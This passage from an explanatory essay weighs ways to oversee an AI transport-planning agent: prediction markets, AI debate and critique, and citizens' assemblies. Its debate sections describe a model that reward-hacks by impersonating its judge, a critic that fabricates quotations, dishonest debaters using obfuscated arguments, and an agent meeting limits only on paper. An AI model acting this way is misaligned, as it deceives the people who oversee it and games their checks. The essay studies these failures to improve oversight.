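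The reply is more convincing for a nation's tax policy than for a town's buses, because few residents would study a roster to protect 15 euros a year. According to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), Google, Microsoft and the CIA have all tried small internal prediction markets, with mixed success. Public platforms now handle billions of dollars a month, but a bus market would be more like the internal trials. AI systems could trade in it cheaply, but they might repeat the planning agent's mistakes if they ran on the same model.

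A taxi company might also pay to push down the price of the plan with late buses. Hanson argues that known manipulators make a market more accurate, because they lose money on average and so attract informed traders. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested manipulation in the field. In 817 markets on the platform Manifold, they randomly pushed the price up by 5 percentage points, pushed it down by 5, or left it alone. Other traders partly reversed the pushes, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. The platform rewarded traders mostly with charity donations and status, but a follow-up in a currency that could be exchanged for dollars gave broadly similar results.

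These trades were small and random, and a taxi company that bet heavily in one direction might arouse more suspicion. Still, a lasting shift of even two or three cents could reverse a choice between options priced at 52 and 50 cents.

A trader can even profit by steering the town to a worse option. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises a result by Othman and Sandholm, who found that this can happen in certain kinds of decision market even when the trader has no interest in the outcome itself. Suppose the contract for today's service trades at its true value of 50 cents, while the plan's contract trades at 30 but is worth 45. A trader who knows this and buys until the price reaches 45 earns nothing, because the town still rejects the plan and the trades are cancelled. If she keeps buying until the price reaches 51, the town adopts the plan. She has paid an average of about 40 cents per contract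 and collects 45.

### Whether prices show what a plan would cause

There is a dispute about whether prices in such markets measure a policy's effect at all. Suppose the council consults the markets but keeps the final say, and traders suspect that it would adopt the plan only if it had quietly found money for new drivers. The price of the plan's contract would then be high partly because adoption would signal healthy finances, which would have helped the buses even without the plan.

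The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that putting the market in charge doesn't automatically solve this. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has a contract that pays a dollar for heads, but only the coin with the higher-priced contract gets flipped, and the other market is cancelled.

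The possibility of a refund makes uncertain options look better than they are. Coin A is the better bet, but traders will pay more for coin B if they expect to learn before the market closes whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. They collect a dollar if it always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses, the market is cancelled and they get their money back.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that B's price would be far too high, but says this happens only because information arrives after people set the price and before anyone makes the decision. A council can avoid this by announcing exactly when it will decide, using the prices from just before that moment, and letting people with inside knowledge trade. If it doesn't know when it will decide, it can hold a market before each possible date and include "wait" as an option. Somebody has run the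 coin example as an experiment in which traders learned, 24 hours before the market closed, what coin B was. They overpriced B at first, as Dynomight had predicted, but the closing prices were right.

Hanson's argument seems stronger, as long as the council binds itself to a date. His timing rule doesn't stop the trader who profits from a bad decision, however. Having the council sometimes choose at random addresses both problems, because every contract then has a chance of paying out, whatever its price. The drawback is that the town must occasionally run a bus network it believes is worse.

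### Who writes the measure

Even perfect forecasts would only be as good as *W*, the official measure of welfare. *Issues with Futarchy* warns that such a measure invites corruption and will stop tracking real welfare once everybody is trying to raise it. Hanson would have several agencies measure the same thing and use the median. He would also expand the measure over time to include things that are hard to count, such as the beauty of city centres, which independent commissions could rank.

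Actual trials have used much simpler measures. *Where are all the decision markets* describes MetaDAO, which governs start-ups by adopting proposals that traders expect to raise the price of the start-up's token. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports on a 2025 contest in which markets and a human council each picked five projects for grants, aiming to attract more deposits to a blockchain network. A computer can record token prices and deposits, but a town's residents would have to debate matters such as benches and hills.

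A small group may also end up writing the measure. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that a handful of people might settle the values built into a market, even if a routine vote approves those values. If the group left access out of the measure, the plan would win, as it did under the shortened consequence report, and residents would see only the prices. *Prediction Laundering* (2026), a study of the betting platform Polymarket, is named for the way a price can make contested, value-laden judgments look like a neutral probability.

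### Public aims for AI systems

Some AI developers already write down the aims and limits of their models in a document called a constitution. In Anthropic's original method, *Constitutional AI*, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the developer then trains it on the results. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, let the public write the principles. About 1,000 Americans proposed statements online and voted on each other's. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public version showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

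The project showed that a developer could train a model on publicly chosen principles without making it less capable, but public votes did not become the normal way to write a constitution. Anthropic added one principle from the project, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Two years later, Frazier (2026) wrote in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that no formal democratic oversight had shaped Claude's constitution or the equivalent documents at other leading companies.

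Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States, with 100 members chosen at random to be representative of the country, much like a citizens' assembly. They would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. The council would pick three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. Only companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test how models trained on each constitution behave and could recall the council if the technology changed.

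Choosing from a list is much easier than drafting, and it resembles choosing between party programmes in an election. It also gives power to whoever compiles the list and writes the briefing, and in this proposal AI companies would help with both. Frazier presents the scheme as a sketch. Even a good constitution would be too general for the bus example, since it might require an agent to respect vulnerable people without specifying how far an older resident should have to walk.

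Public control need not be limited to one document. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, look for every point in building and running an AI system at which people could reasonably want a say:

| Point of control | What the public might decide |
|---|---|
| Authorising the use | Whether to use AI for this purpose at all |
| Collecting data | Which data to use and how to gather it |
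| Labelling data | Which labels to use and whose labels to trust |
| Choosing the model's design | How much to care about explainability or environmental impact |
| Setting training objectives | How to balance accuracy, safety, fairness and cost |
| Running the system | How to adjust its behaviour |

They treat the finished system as a *social choice function*, the mathematical form of an aggregation rule:

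$$f(R_1, R_2, \dots, R_n) = x$$

Here $R_i$ is person *i*'s ranking of the options and *x* is the option the system picks. Describing an AI system this way lets people apply standard tests from voting theory to it. For instance, suppose an agent would choose the compromise network, and then some residents rank it higher while nothing else changes. If the agent now switched to another network, it would be responding to residents' wishes in the wrong direction.

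Bachmann and colleagues offer a way to analyse public control but don't test any particular procedure. Their list also shows how little control a town has. A council that hires an existing agent can decide whether to use it and what instructions to give it, but the developer has already made the other choices.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to feeding preferences into a function. People construct their preferences from deeper reasons and values, and they may have no fixed exchange rate between two things they care about. Adding up such preferences may not track anyone's welfare, and it gives people an incentive to misstate what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have everyone with a stake negotiate norms for each role an AI system plays, much as a profession has standards for its members.

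The norms for a town's transport planner might require it to name the people a plan makes worse off, and forbid it to cut anyone off from the hospital. People with very different priorities could agree to these norms. A large gain for shift workers could not override them, whereas it could outweigh other people's losses in an average across residents. But many networks would satisfy both norms, and the town would still have to choose between them. Negotiating the norms also favours groups with time and organisation, so it may leave out people like a cleaner from the next village.

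### When the aims meet a plan

Almost everyone in the town could support the aim of "shorter waits, good access and low cost", but it isn't enough to decide whether to adopt the plan. The agent also needs to know how residents would trade these goals against each other. Thomas Christiano counts such trade-offs among the aims, so he would ask residents for them as well, which would make the public's task nearly as demanding as weighing a consequence report. Setting the trade-offs in advance may be even harder, because swing weights depend on the range of the options, which nobody knows before the agent has drafted any. Residents could instead give a rate in fixed units, such as one minute of waiting for every 50 homes that lose a stop, but they might feel differently about the first 50 homes and the last 50.

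Limits are easier to set early because people don't have to decide how much of one aim to trade for another. But limits can be too rigid. The compromise has the highest average score of the three options, yet it keeps only 84% of homes near a stop, below the 85% limit. The town would have to reject it or change a rule it had just made. An agent that knows the limit might also meet it only on paper, for example with stops that get one bus a day.

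A deeper problem is that choosing the means also involves value judgments. Henry Richardson's *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) criticises the idea that legislatures can settle the ends and leave agencies a merely technical choice of means. An agent could shorten waits by tracking passengers' phones, or by splitting drivers' shifts around four unpaid hours in the middle of the day. People who voted for shorter waits did not vote for either method. Hanson's measure can count such methods as bad in themselves, but only if somebody thinks of them before the market opens.

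People also change their aims when they see what pursuing them involves. Richardson's earlier book, *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), describes how people reason about a vague end by making it more specific. Residents who voted for later buses might see the cost of a night roster and realise that what they wanted was a safe way home, which shared taxis could provide more cheaply. If the public only voted on aims, they would not get the chance to learn this.

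Futarchy partly addresses the risk that the town will leave something out of *W*. Hanson adds a veto market, which forecasts welfare as representatives will define it a year later. If traders expect the town to regret an omission, they can block the plan now. But this works only if the town reconsiders its aims from time to time, and it will have little reason to do so if nobody looks at the plans.

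Somebody also has to check that a plan serves the aims. The 85% limit and the rules on drivers' hours are easy to check before the first bus runs. A fall in waits can only be forecast at that stage, and a market settles bets on it only after two years. Without a market, the council would need auditors or AI critics to check the 300 steps against the aims. Many of those steps will involve choices that the aims don't cover, such as which of two streets loses its stop. The council could ask the agent to flag these choices and then review only those, but it would be relying on the agent to recognise which of its choices were not purely technical.

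## The case for judging plans with the help of AI critics

AI critics could help people judge the plan itself, as well as check it against the public's aims and limits. People find it much easier to confirm a mistake than to discover it. A council officer might never notice that step 212 removes the only stop on a housing estate, but could confirm it in a minute once a critic pointed to the step. If AI critics as capable as the planning agent search the whole plan for faults, people may be able to judge it without following most of it. The town would also depend less on the agent's honesty, because critics could identify what the agent left out of its consequence report.

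### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making statements, which can support their own answer or attack the other one.
4. The judge picks a winner.

Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because a liar has to keep a false story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. If the claim is true, both systems do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. This would be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by changing its strategy alone. Under the original proposal, judges are also told to vote against any debater they catch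 in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that an ideal debater would then never lie, provided that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

Debate also lets a judge settle a long argument by looking at a small part of it. A debater who defends a false total must give a false figure for at least one of its parts. The opponent picks that part, asks for a breakdown, and repeats the process until the judge can check what remains. If each round halves the number of disputed steps, nine rounds can reduce 300 steps to one, since 2⁹ is 512.

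*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a theoretical result that a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides of a debate play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, including some that would probably take it an astronomically long time.

### One claim about the buses

Suppose the town has 10,000 homes, and the agent forecasts that the share with a stop within 400 m will fall from 90% to 84%. That means 600 homes will lose their stop. A critic from a rival developer estimates that 1,200 will.

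The critic asks how many homes in each district will lose their stop. The agent gives 100 for the north, 200 for the east, 150 for the south and 150 for the west. The critic accepts the first three figures but says the west's should be 750. It asks for a breakdown of the west, and the agent gives 60 on Station Street, 70 on Hill Lane and 20 on the Millside estate. The critic disputes only the Millside figure, which it says should be 620 because the agent counted a stop that step 212 removes.

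A council officer can now settle the matter by reading only step 212 of the plan's 300 steps and counting homes on a map. If the critic is right, the total is 1,200 and only 78% of homes will have a stop nearby.

This procedure catches only the errors that a critic notices, so it could miss one if both systems rely on the same outdated list of addresses. The rule that a liar loses is useful for training debaters, but it would be a poor way to choose a bus network, because a plan defended with a false claim may still be worth adopting. Residents might accept 78% in return for shorter waits and later buses.

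### Consultancy and critique

In *consultancy*, a single AI adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people reviewing an AI model's answer are usually in the judge's position. A council that asks the planning agent to explain its own plan is in the same position. In experiments with human advisers, Michael and colleagues found that judges often made mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

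Consultancy may get worse as AI improves. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI models argued about a story that the judges could not read. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, even when those consultants were wrong, so the judges' accuracy fell. Debate helped the judges, partly because debaters could quote passages from the hidden story. A council could in principle read all 300 steps, but it would still help to have a debater quote the relevant one.

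*Critique* requires fewer resources than debate. An independent AI system reviews the plan once and reports any faults it finds. It can also conclude that the plan is sound, whereas a debater often has to defend the side it is assigned.

### When an honest critic can lose

A dishonest debater can build an argument from so many plausible steps that an honest opponent can't find the false one. Google DeepMind discusses these *obfuscated arguments* in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The count of homes was easy to split into districts, but a forecast of 11-minute waits may depend on thousands of assumptions about traffic, breakdowns and drivers. The critic might be sure the forecast is too low but unable to show the officer which assumptions are wrong.

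*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) proposes a different game, in which one system breaks a claim into simpler ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The paper's guarantee holds only under certain mathematical conditions, which arguments about real traffic may not meet.

Judges also need some ability of their own. Irving and Askell suggested in 2019 that debate helps only judges above a minimum level, and only experiments with people can show whether human judges reach it.

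### A test with 507 people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported a test with 507 participants. The researchers chose ten technical topics that most people know little about, such as controlled fusion and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each. Each pair had one true statement and one plausible false one. The statements in one pair differed on whether the Frontier supercomputer was the first public machine to reach exascale speed (a billion billion calculations per second) or only petascale speed, which is a thousand times slower.

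Participants first picked a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three rounds and at most 100 words per turn, and answered again. Another group questioned a single copy, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and for the false one in others. The researchers also asked participants about the general topic and balanced the number who began with the right and the wrong idea about it, so that they could see whether debate corrected mistakes or created them.

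| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Most people who changed their minds after a debate switched to the true statement. Of the 92 people who judged a debate alone, 54 began with the false statement, and 19 of them switched to the true one. Only 4 of the 38 who began with the true statement switched away from it. In the consultancy group, 16 of 80 people switched to the true statement and 18 switched away. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, so a council that relies on the planning agent to explain its own plan may become more confident without judging the plan more accurately.

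The researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and combined their separate answers afterwards without having them meet. Voting improved accuracy, as the jury theorem predicts for voters who make independent mistakes and are right more often than not. Weighting votes by confidence made sense because 75% of judgments with a confidence of at least 85 were correct, compared with 61% of all judgments. Other groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

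These results support debate, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also happened to start below 50%, so it had more mistakes to correct than the consultancy group. A planning agent that is usually right would be a much better consultant than one that researchers often told to defend a falsehood. The statements were also short and simple, unlike a forecast built on 300 steps.

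### AI judges and like-minded panels

A town that receives several plans a week could not convene human judges for every disputed claim, so it might want AI systems to judge some of them. Most of the weaker AI judges in the same study gained little or nothing from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that could be due to chance) and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could add little. When the researchers instructed five of the larger models to start from a true or a false belief, debate clearly helped two of them.

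Carro and colleagues also formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving some copies a true belief and others a false one. After reading a debate, the judges discussed it, and those in the minority tended to give way to the majority. In panels of seven, 16.5% of minority judges who began with the true belief gave up the correct answer, while 8.6% of those who began with the false belief adopted the correct answer. In panels of three, the figures were 25.8% and 17.7%. Requiring a panel of three to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

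Panels that mixed different models and simulated backgrounds did better. On seven-judge panels, 11.1% of minority judges who held the true belief gave in to the majority, compared with 27.8% of those who held the false one. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but adding more judges alone brought no reliable gain. The researchers did not test whether like-minded people behave the same way. Still, a council that used AI judges would have good reason to take them from several developers and to record each verdict before discussion.

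### What makes a critic useful

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps an AI judge. They used programming and logic problems, whose solutions a computer can check. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers wanted to know whether the judge's verdicts could serve as a reward signal, the score that determines which answers a model learns to repeat in training.

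Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. It raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. A critic can make a judge less careful. One judge in these two pairings did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

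Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the bus town's council could use the two conditions to test a critic before relying on it. It could plant known errors in old timetables, then see whether the critic finds more of them than the officers do and whether the officers check what it reports. The council might not need a full debate, because a single critique produced nearly all of the gain and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues hope critics will also help with tasks such as long-term planning, but they have not tested this.

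Debate may matter more while a model is being trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding which solutions to reward. Models trained this way often learn to *reward hack*, or earn reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Without a critic, the model learned to add comments that impersonated the judge. It did so in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete, and its accuracy fell after an early peak.

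The researchers then gave the same model a second role as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability is valuable because developers can't tell when to stop training if nobody has an answer key.

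The critic also needed restraints. Without a word limit, it overwhelmed the judge with long objections and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. Late in training, the critic rarely conceded, and it quibbled over wording even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. With an even weaker judge, it made up quotations. Letting the first player reply made that judge more reliable, although replies had made no difference in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. A town that buys a critic trained to win arguments should let the planning agent reply to it.

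### Letting the advisers resolve their disagreement

Two AI advisers that disagree about the number of homes might be using different maps. In a debate, both would have to keep defending their figures. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the advisers change their answers instead. In each of up to five rounds, they look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which they disagree. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and at the end a judge reads the exchange and decides.

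The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of two advisers had started with the right answer. Weak AI judges were correct 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. Judges who only read separate arguments from the two advisers were correct 57.0% of the time, so debate was worse than no exchange on these questions.

The judge contributes little to this success. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. If they agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, the judge will probably approve it. The method also assumes that the advisers are honest. The gain disappeared with stronger judges, who did slightly better with debate. Always following the better adviser in each pair would have given 64.6%, but a judge would not know in advance which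 adviser was better. For the bus plan, the method might work best as a first stage that clears up honest misunderstandings and leaves the remaining cruxes for the council.

### Confirmation bias

People judge differently once they know what an AI system recommends. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this in two experiments whose participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people answered four questions each on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and could question an AI model about them. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model's own answers. Half of the participants had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This did not raise their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

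In the second experiment, 106 people each read the AI's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question researching the answer online. Half also received an AI-written list of points to investigate, but it did not help. They scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any of the AI's claims made people trust its conclusion. Ten people who worked without AI also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who used it, though the group was too small to support firm conclusions.

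Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from a more optimistic 2022 study, in which people with an AI assistant did better than either people or the AI alone. They found signs that participants had answered the questions they knew and left the rest to the model. That strategy will become less useful as models learn the facts that only people know now. Residents know things about their streets that an agent doesn't, but they have no such advantage on depot schedules.

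If the agent has drafted two new networks, the council can take a precaution based on the first experiment and show residents the case for and against each before revealing which one the agent recommends. This is harder when the choice is between a new network and the current bus network, because everybody will know that the agent proposed the new one.

### Debating the facts and voting on the trade-offs

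Researchers could measure accuracy in all these experiments because the questions had right answers. Partly for this reason, Carro and colleagues left out politically divisive topics, on which a debate might change people's views without improving their judgment. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving equations with choosing the more beneficial of two immigration policies, where a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that flattering or plausible arguments may be harder to tell from sound ones when a question is subjective.

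A debate can correct the probabilities $P(o \mid p)$ in the earlier formula but not the values $u_i(o)$. If two AI systems instead debated whether the plan is good, they would learn to appeal to whoever was judging, for example by talking about midnight buses to a shift worker and about lost stops to an older resident. The verdict would then depend more on who was judging than on the plan.

A town could therefore debate the factual claims and vote on the trade-offs:

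1. The agent lists the factual claims behind its consequence report.
2. Critics dispute the claims they think are false, and a jury rules on each dispute.
3. The council corrects the report.
4. Residents vote on the corrected report, or the council applies the weights they have already given.

This resembles Hanson's futarchy, with debates in place of betting markets. It has the advantage that a jury can ask for reasons, which a market price doesn't provide.

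A single correction can change the decision. With the swing weights from the earlier example and 84% of homes near a stop, the plan scores 0.75 among shift workers, 0.7 among school families and 0.5 among older residents. Its average is 0.65, compared with 0.5 for today's service. Once the debate about Millside corrects the share of homes near a stop to 78%, the plan's average falls to 0.5, the same as today's service, although no resident's values have changed.

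The division is less clear in practice, because some factual claims contain value judgments. Suppose the homes on Hill Lane are 350 m from a stop in a straight line but 900 m on foot, because a railway is in between. The agent and the critic could agree on both distances and still disagree about whether Hill Lane has "a stop within 400 m". Residents should decide which distance counts, but they may not know there is a choice until a critic points it out.

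Jurors also need values to decide how much proof to demand. Suppose a critic alleges that the new timetable would leave some patients without a bus to the dialysis clinic, and the jury isn't sure. If *L* is the harm of ignoring a true allegation and *C* is the cost of acting on a false one, the jury should act when the probability *p* that the allegation is true satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

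A juror who thinks a missed treatment is nine times as bad as an unnecessary redraft would order a redraft at any probability above 10%, while one who thinks they are equally bad would require more than 50%. The two could agree that the probability is 30% and still disagree about the ruling. The council can avoid part of this problem by reporting the 30% and letting residents weigh it, but then the jury has to produce reliable probabilities as well as verdicts.

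Mistakes also accumulate when a report depends on several rulings. The weighted votes in Carro and colleagues' study were right about 65% of the time. At that rate, a jury ruling on five disputed claims would get all five right only about 12% of the time, if its errors were independent. Juries should do better on questions like the count of homes at Millside, but it still makes sense to debate only the few claims that could change the vote.

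To choose those claims, a critic needs some idea of what residents care about, as the agent does when it writes its report. The council could give each group its own critic, like the rival informants in economic theory, with one looking only for harm to older residents. The cleaner from the next village would also need a critic, and the council could forget to appoint one.

Residents' preferences may also affect what they believe. Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people had weak opinions, but someone about to lose her stop may favour the critic's figures before hearing the argument. A jury drawn from several groups would at least include people with different leanings.

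People may also revise their aims once they see what a plan involves, so the vote has to come after the debate. A new concern may require another debate before the vote. Few residents would have time to follow all this, so most would have to rely on the jury's rulings.

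## The case for judgment by representatives

If most residents will rely on other people's rulings anyway, the town can at least choose those people well and give them enough time. Suppose it takes 25 hours to understand the bus plan, hear the critics and weigh the trade-offs. The town's 20,000 adults would need 500,000 hours in total, but a panel of 40 would need only 1,000, which the town could afford to pay for.

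Panel members also have more reason to do the reading. If all the other voters are equally likely to vote either way, a single vote decides a referendum among 20,001 people about once in 180 times, and a decision by a panel of 41 about once in eight. It is probably reasonable for a resident not to study a plan's 300 steps before a referendum, but on a panel her effort is much more likely to change the result.

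### How assemblies and deliberative polls work

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of residents, chosen by lottery, who study a question and recommend an answer. The organisers invite people at random, then draw members from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and gender. Members read a briefing, question experts, talk in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations. The government that called the assembly usually makes the final decision.

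A *deliberative poll* starts in much the same way but ends with a survey, so participants don't have to agree on anything. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), its purpose is to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. The organisers survey participants before and after the discussion, and often put the same questions to a control group that doesn't take part.

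A lottery is fair, but a small one is imprecise. If a town is evenly split on a plan, a random panel of 40 will lean 60–40 or more to one side about 27% of the time, before any discussion. Matching the panel to the town on age helps a little, but people who accept an invitation may still differ from those who ignore it. Deliberative polls often have hundreds of participants, which makes them better at measuring opinion, while smaller assemblies are better at drafting something together.

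### How much people change their minds

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report on the "America in One Room" poll in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* More than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues, while a control group only answered the surveys. According to NORC's *America in One Room*, Democrats and Republicans moderated their views on most of the issues. Democrats' feelings towards Republicans warmed by 13 points, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats by 14. A follow-up that Bradburn co-wrote found differences in how people voted a year later.

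Averages can hide what happened to individuals. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, therefore measured whether discussion changes who agrees with whom. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of participants before and after. Ignoring ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

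Suppose three residents rate the bus plan 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If a discussion raises every rating by one, no pair changes order and τ is 1. If the first resident's rating instead rises to 6, the second's falls to 4 and the third's stays at 8, one of the three pairs reverses, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.

In two online polls, with 6,342 and 1,529 people, τ was lower among those who deliberated than in the control group on 97% and 93% of the questions. But deliberation did not reliably reduce disagreement. People who deliberated sometimes moved closer together and sometimes further apart, while the control groups consistently converged a little when they answered the survey again. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of 80 papers, roughly half of which found more polarization after discussion and half less. A council that convenes a panel should expect considered opinions, but not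 necessarily a consensus.

### Can ordinary people judge technology?

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Harvard could build a laboratory for splicing genes between species. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts how the city gave the question to a board of residents that included a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research with safeguards much like those the scientists had recommended.

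Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, held a similar assembly on AI in 2026. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the organisers mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses and selected a representative group of 40 residents, but reporters who covered the assembly counted 29 members. Each member received $500 for meeting over three weekends, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts their combined work at more than 1,000 hours.

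Members heard from experts, then looked at the AI tools the county already used, which surprised some of them. They also acted out scenes, such as a 911 caller trying to report a heart attack to an obtuse AI operator. Laypeople can debate what error rate is acceptable without knowing how a system works. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that one group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others thought 5% was more appropriate.

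Each recommendation needed 80% support to pass, and 35 of more than 50 did. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) quotes one member who had hoped to "stop everything" but came to understand other people's uses for AI. It also quotes a software engineer who arrived as an enthusiast and began to think about fairness. A county councillor said the council would probably not adopt all the recommendations.

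The 80% rule suits advice better than a decision about buses. Older residents make up a third of the example town and prefer today's service, so they could block both the original plan and the compromise. Snohomish's members were also writing general rules for AI, which is closer to setting aims and limits than to judging a long plan.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* distinguishes four jobs that people might give an assembly. According to the paper, assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether officials acted properly. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical fault, which needs speed and specialist knowledge. In an emergency, officials should act within bounds that an assembly has set in advance. A panel on the bus plan should therefore weigh the trade-offs and leave the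 fact-checking to the critics.

### An assembly on the pace of AI

Time is one reason to use an assembly. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, give another in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026). They argue that an assembly could help rivals trust each other. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said they favoured slower development, but no company or government wants to slow down alone.

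Landemore and Tang compare this to a *stag hunt*. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and waiting for a stag that escapes is worth nothing. A hunter should stay only if the chance that all the others will stay is above 75%. The hunters don't have to be forced to cooperate, but each needs assurance that the others will stay.

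That assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the AI companies choose them and they apply the companies' own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

The argument depends on each side preferring a shared slowdown to a lead of its own. If one government would rather take the lead even when all the others slow down, better assurance that they will do so won't stop it. The assembly would also need technical evaluators to tell it whether a company was keeping its promise. But independence does have value, including in a small town, where older residents may accept a longer walk more readily if the people who found it necessary worked for neither the council nor the agent's developer.

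### Giving each resident an AI delegate

An *AI delegate* is an AI agent that interviews a person and then speaks for them in a group discussion. Delegates could give everyone a representative at any hour, for several plans a week. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested the idea in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, published in November 2026.

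The first experiments used simulated people. Their delegates wrote rules for groups of AI agents in 1,000 discussions, but agreed so quickly that every discussion ended at the earliest permitted round. To make conflict unavoidable, the researchers then had delegates divide a budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and payment for personal data. After each delegate spoke, another AI system revised the group's draft.

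The researchers measured a person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |b_k - g_k|$$

Here $b_k$ is the percentage the person would give to priority *k*, and $g_k$ is the percentage the group gave it. If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

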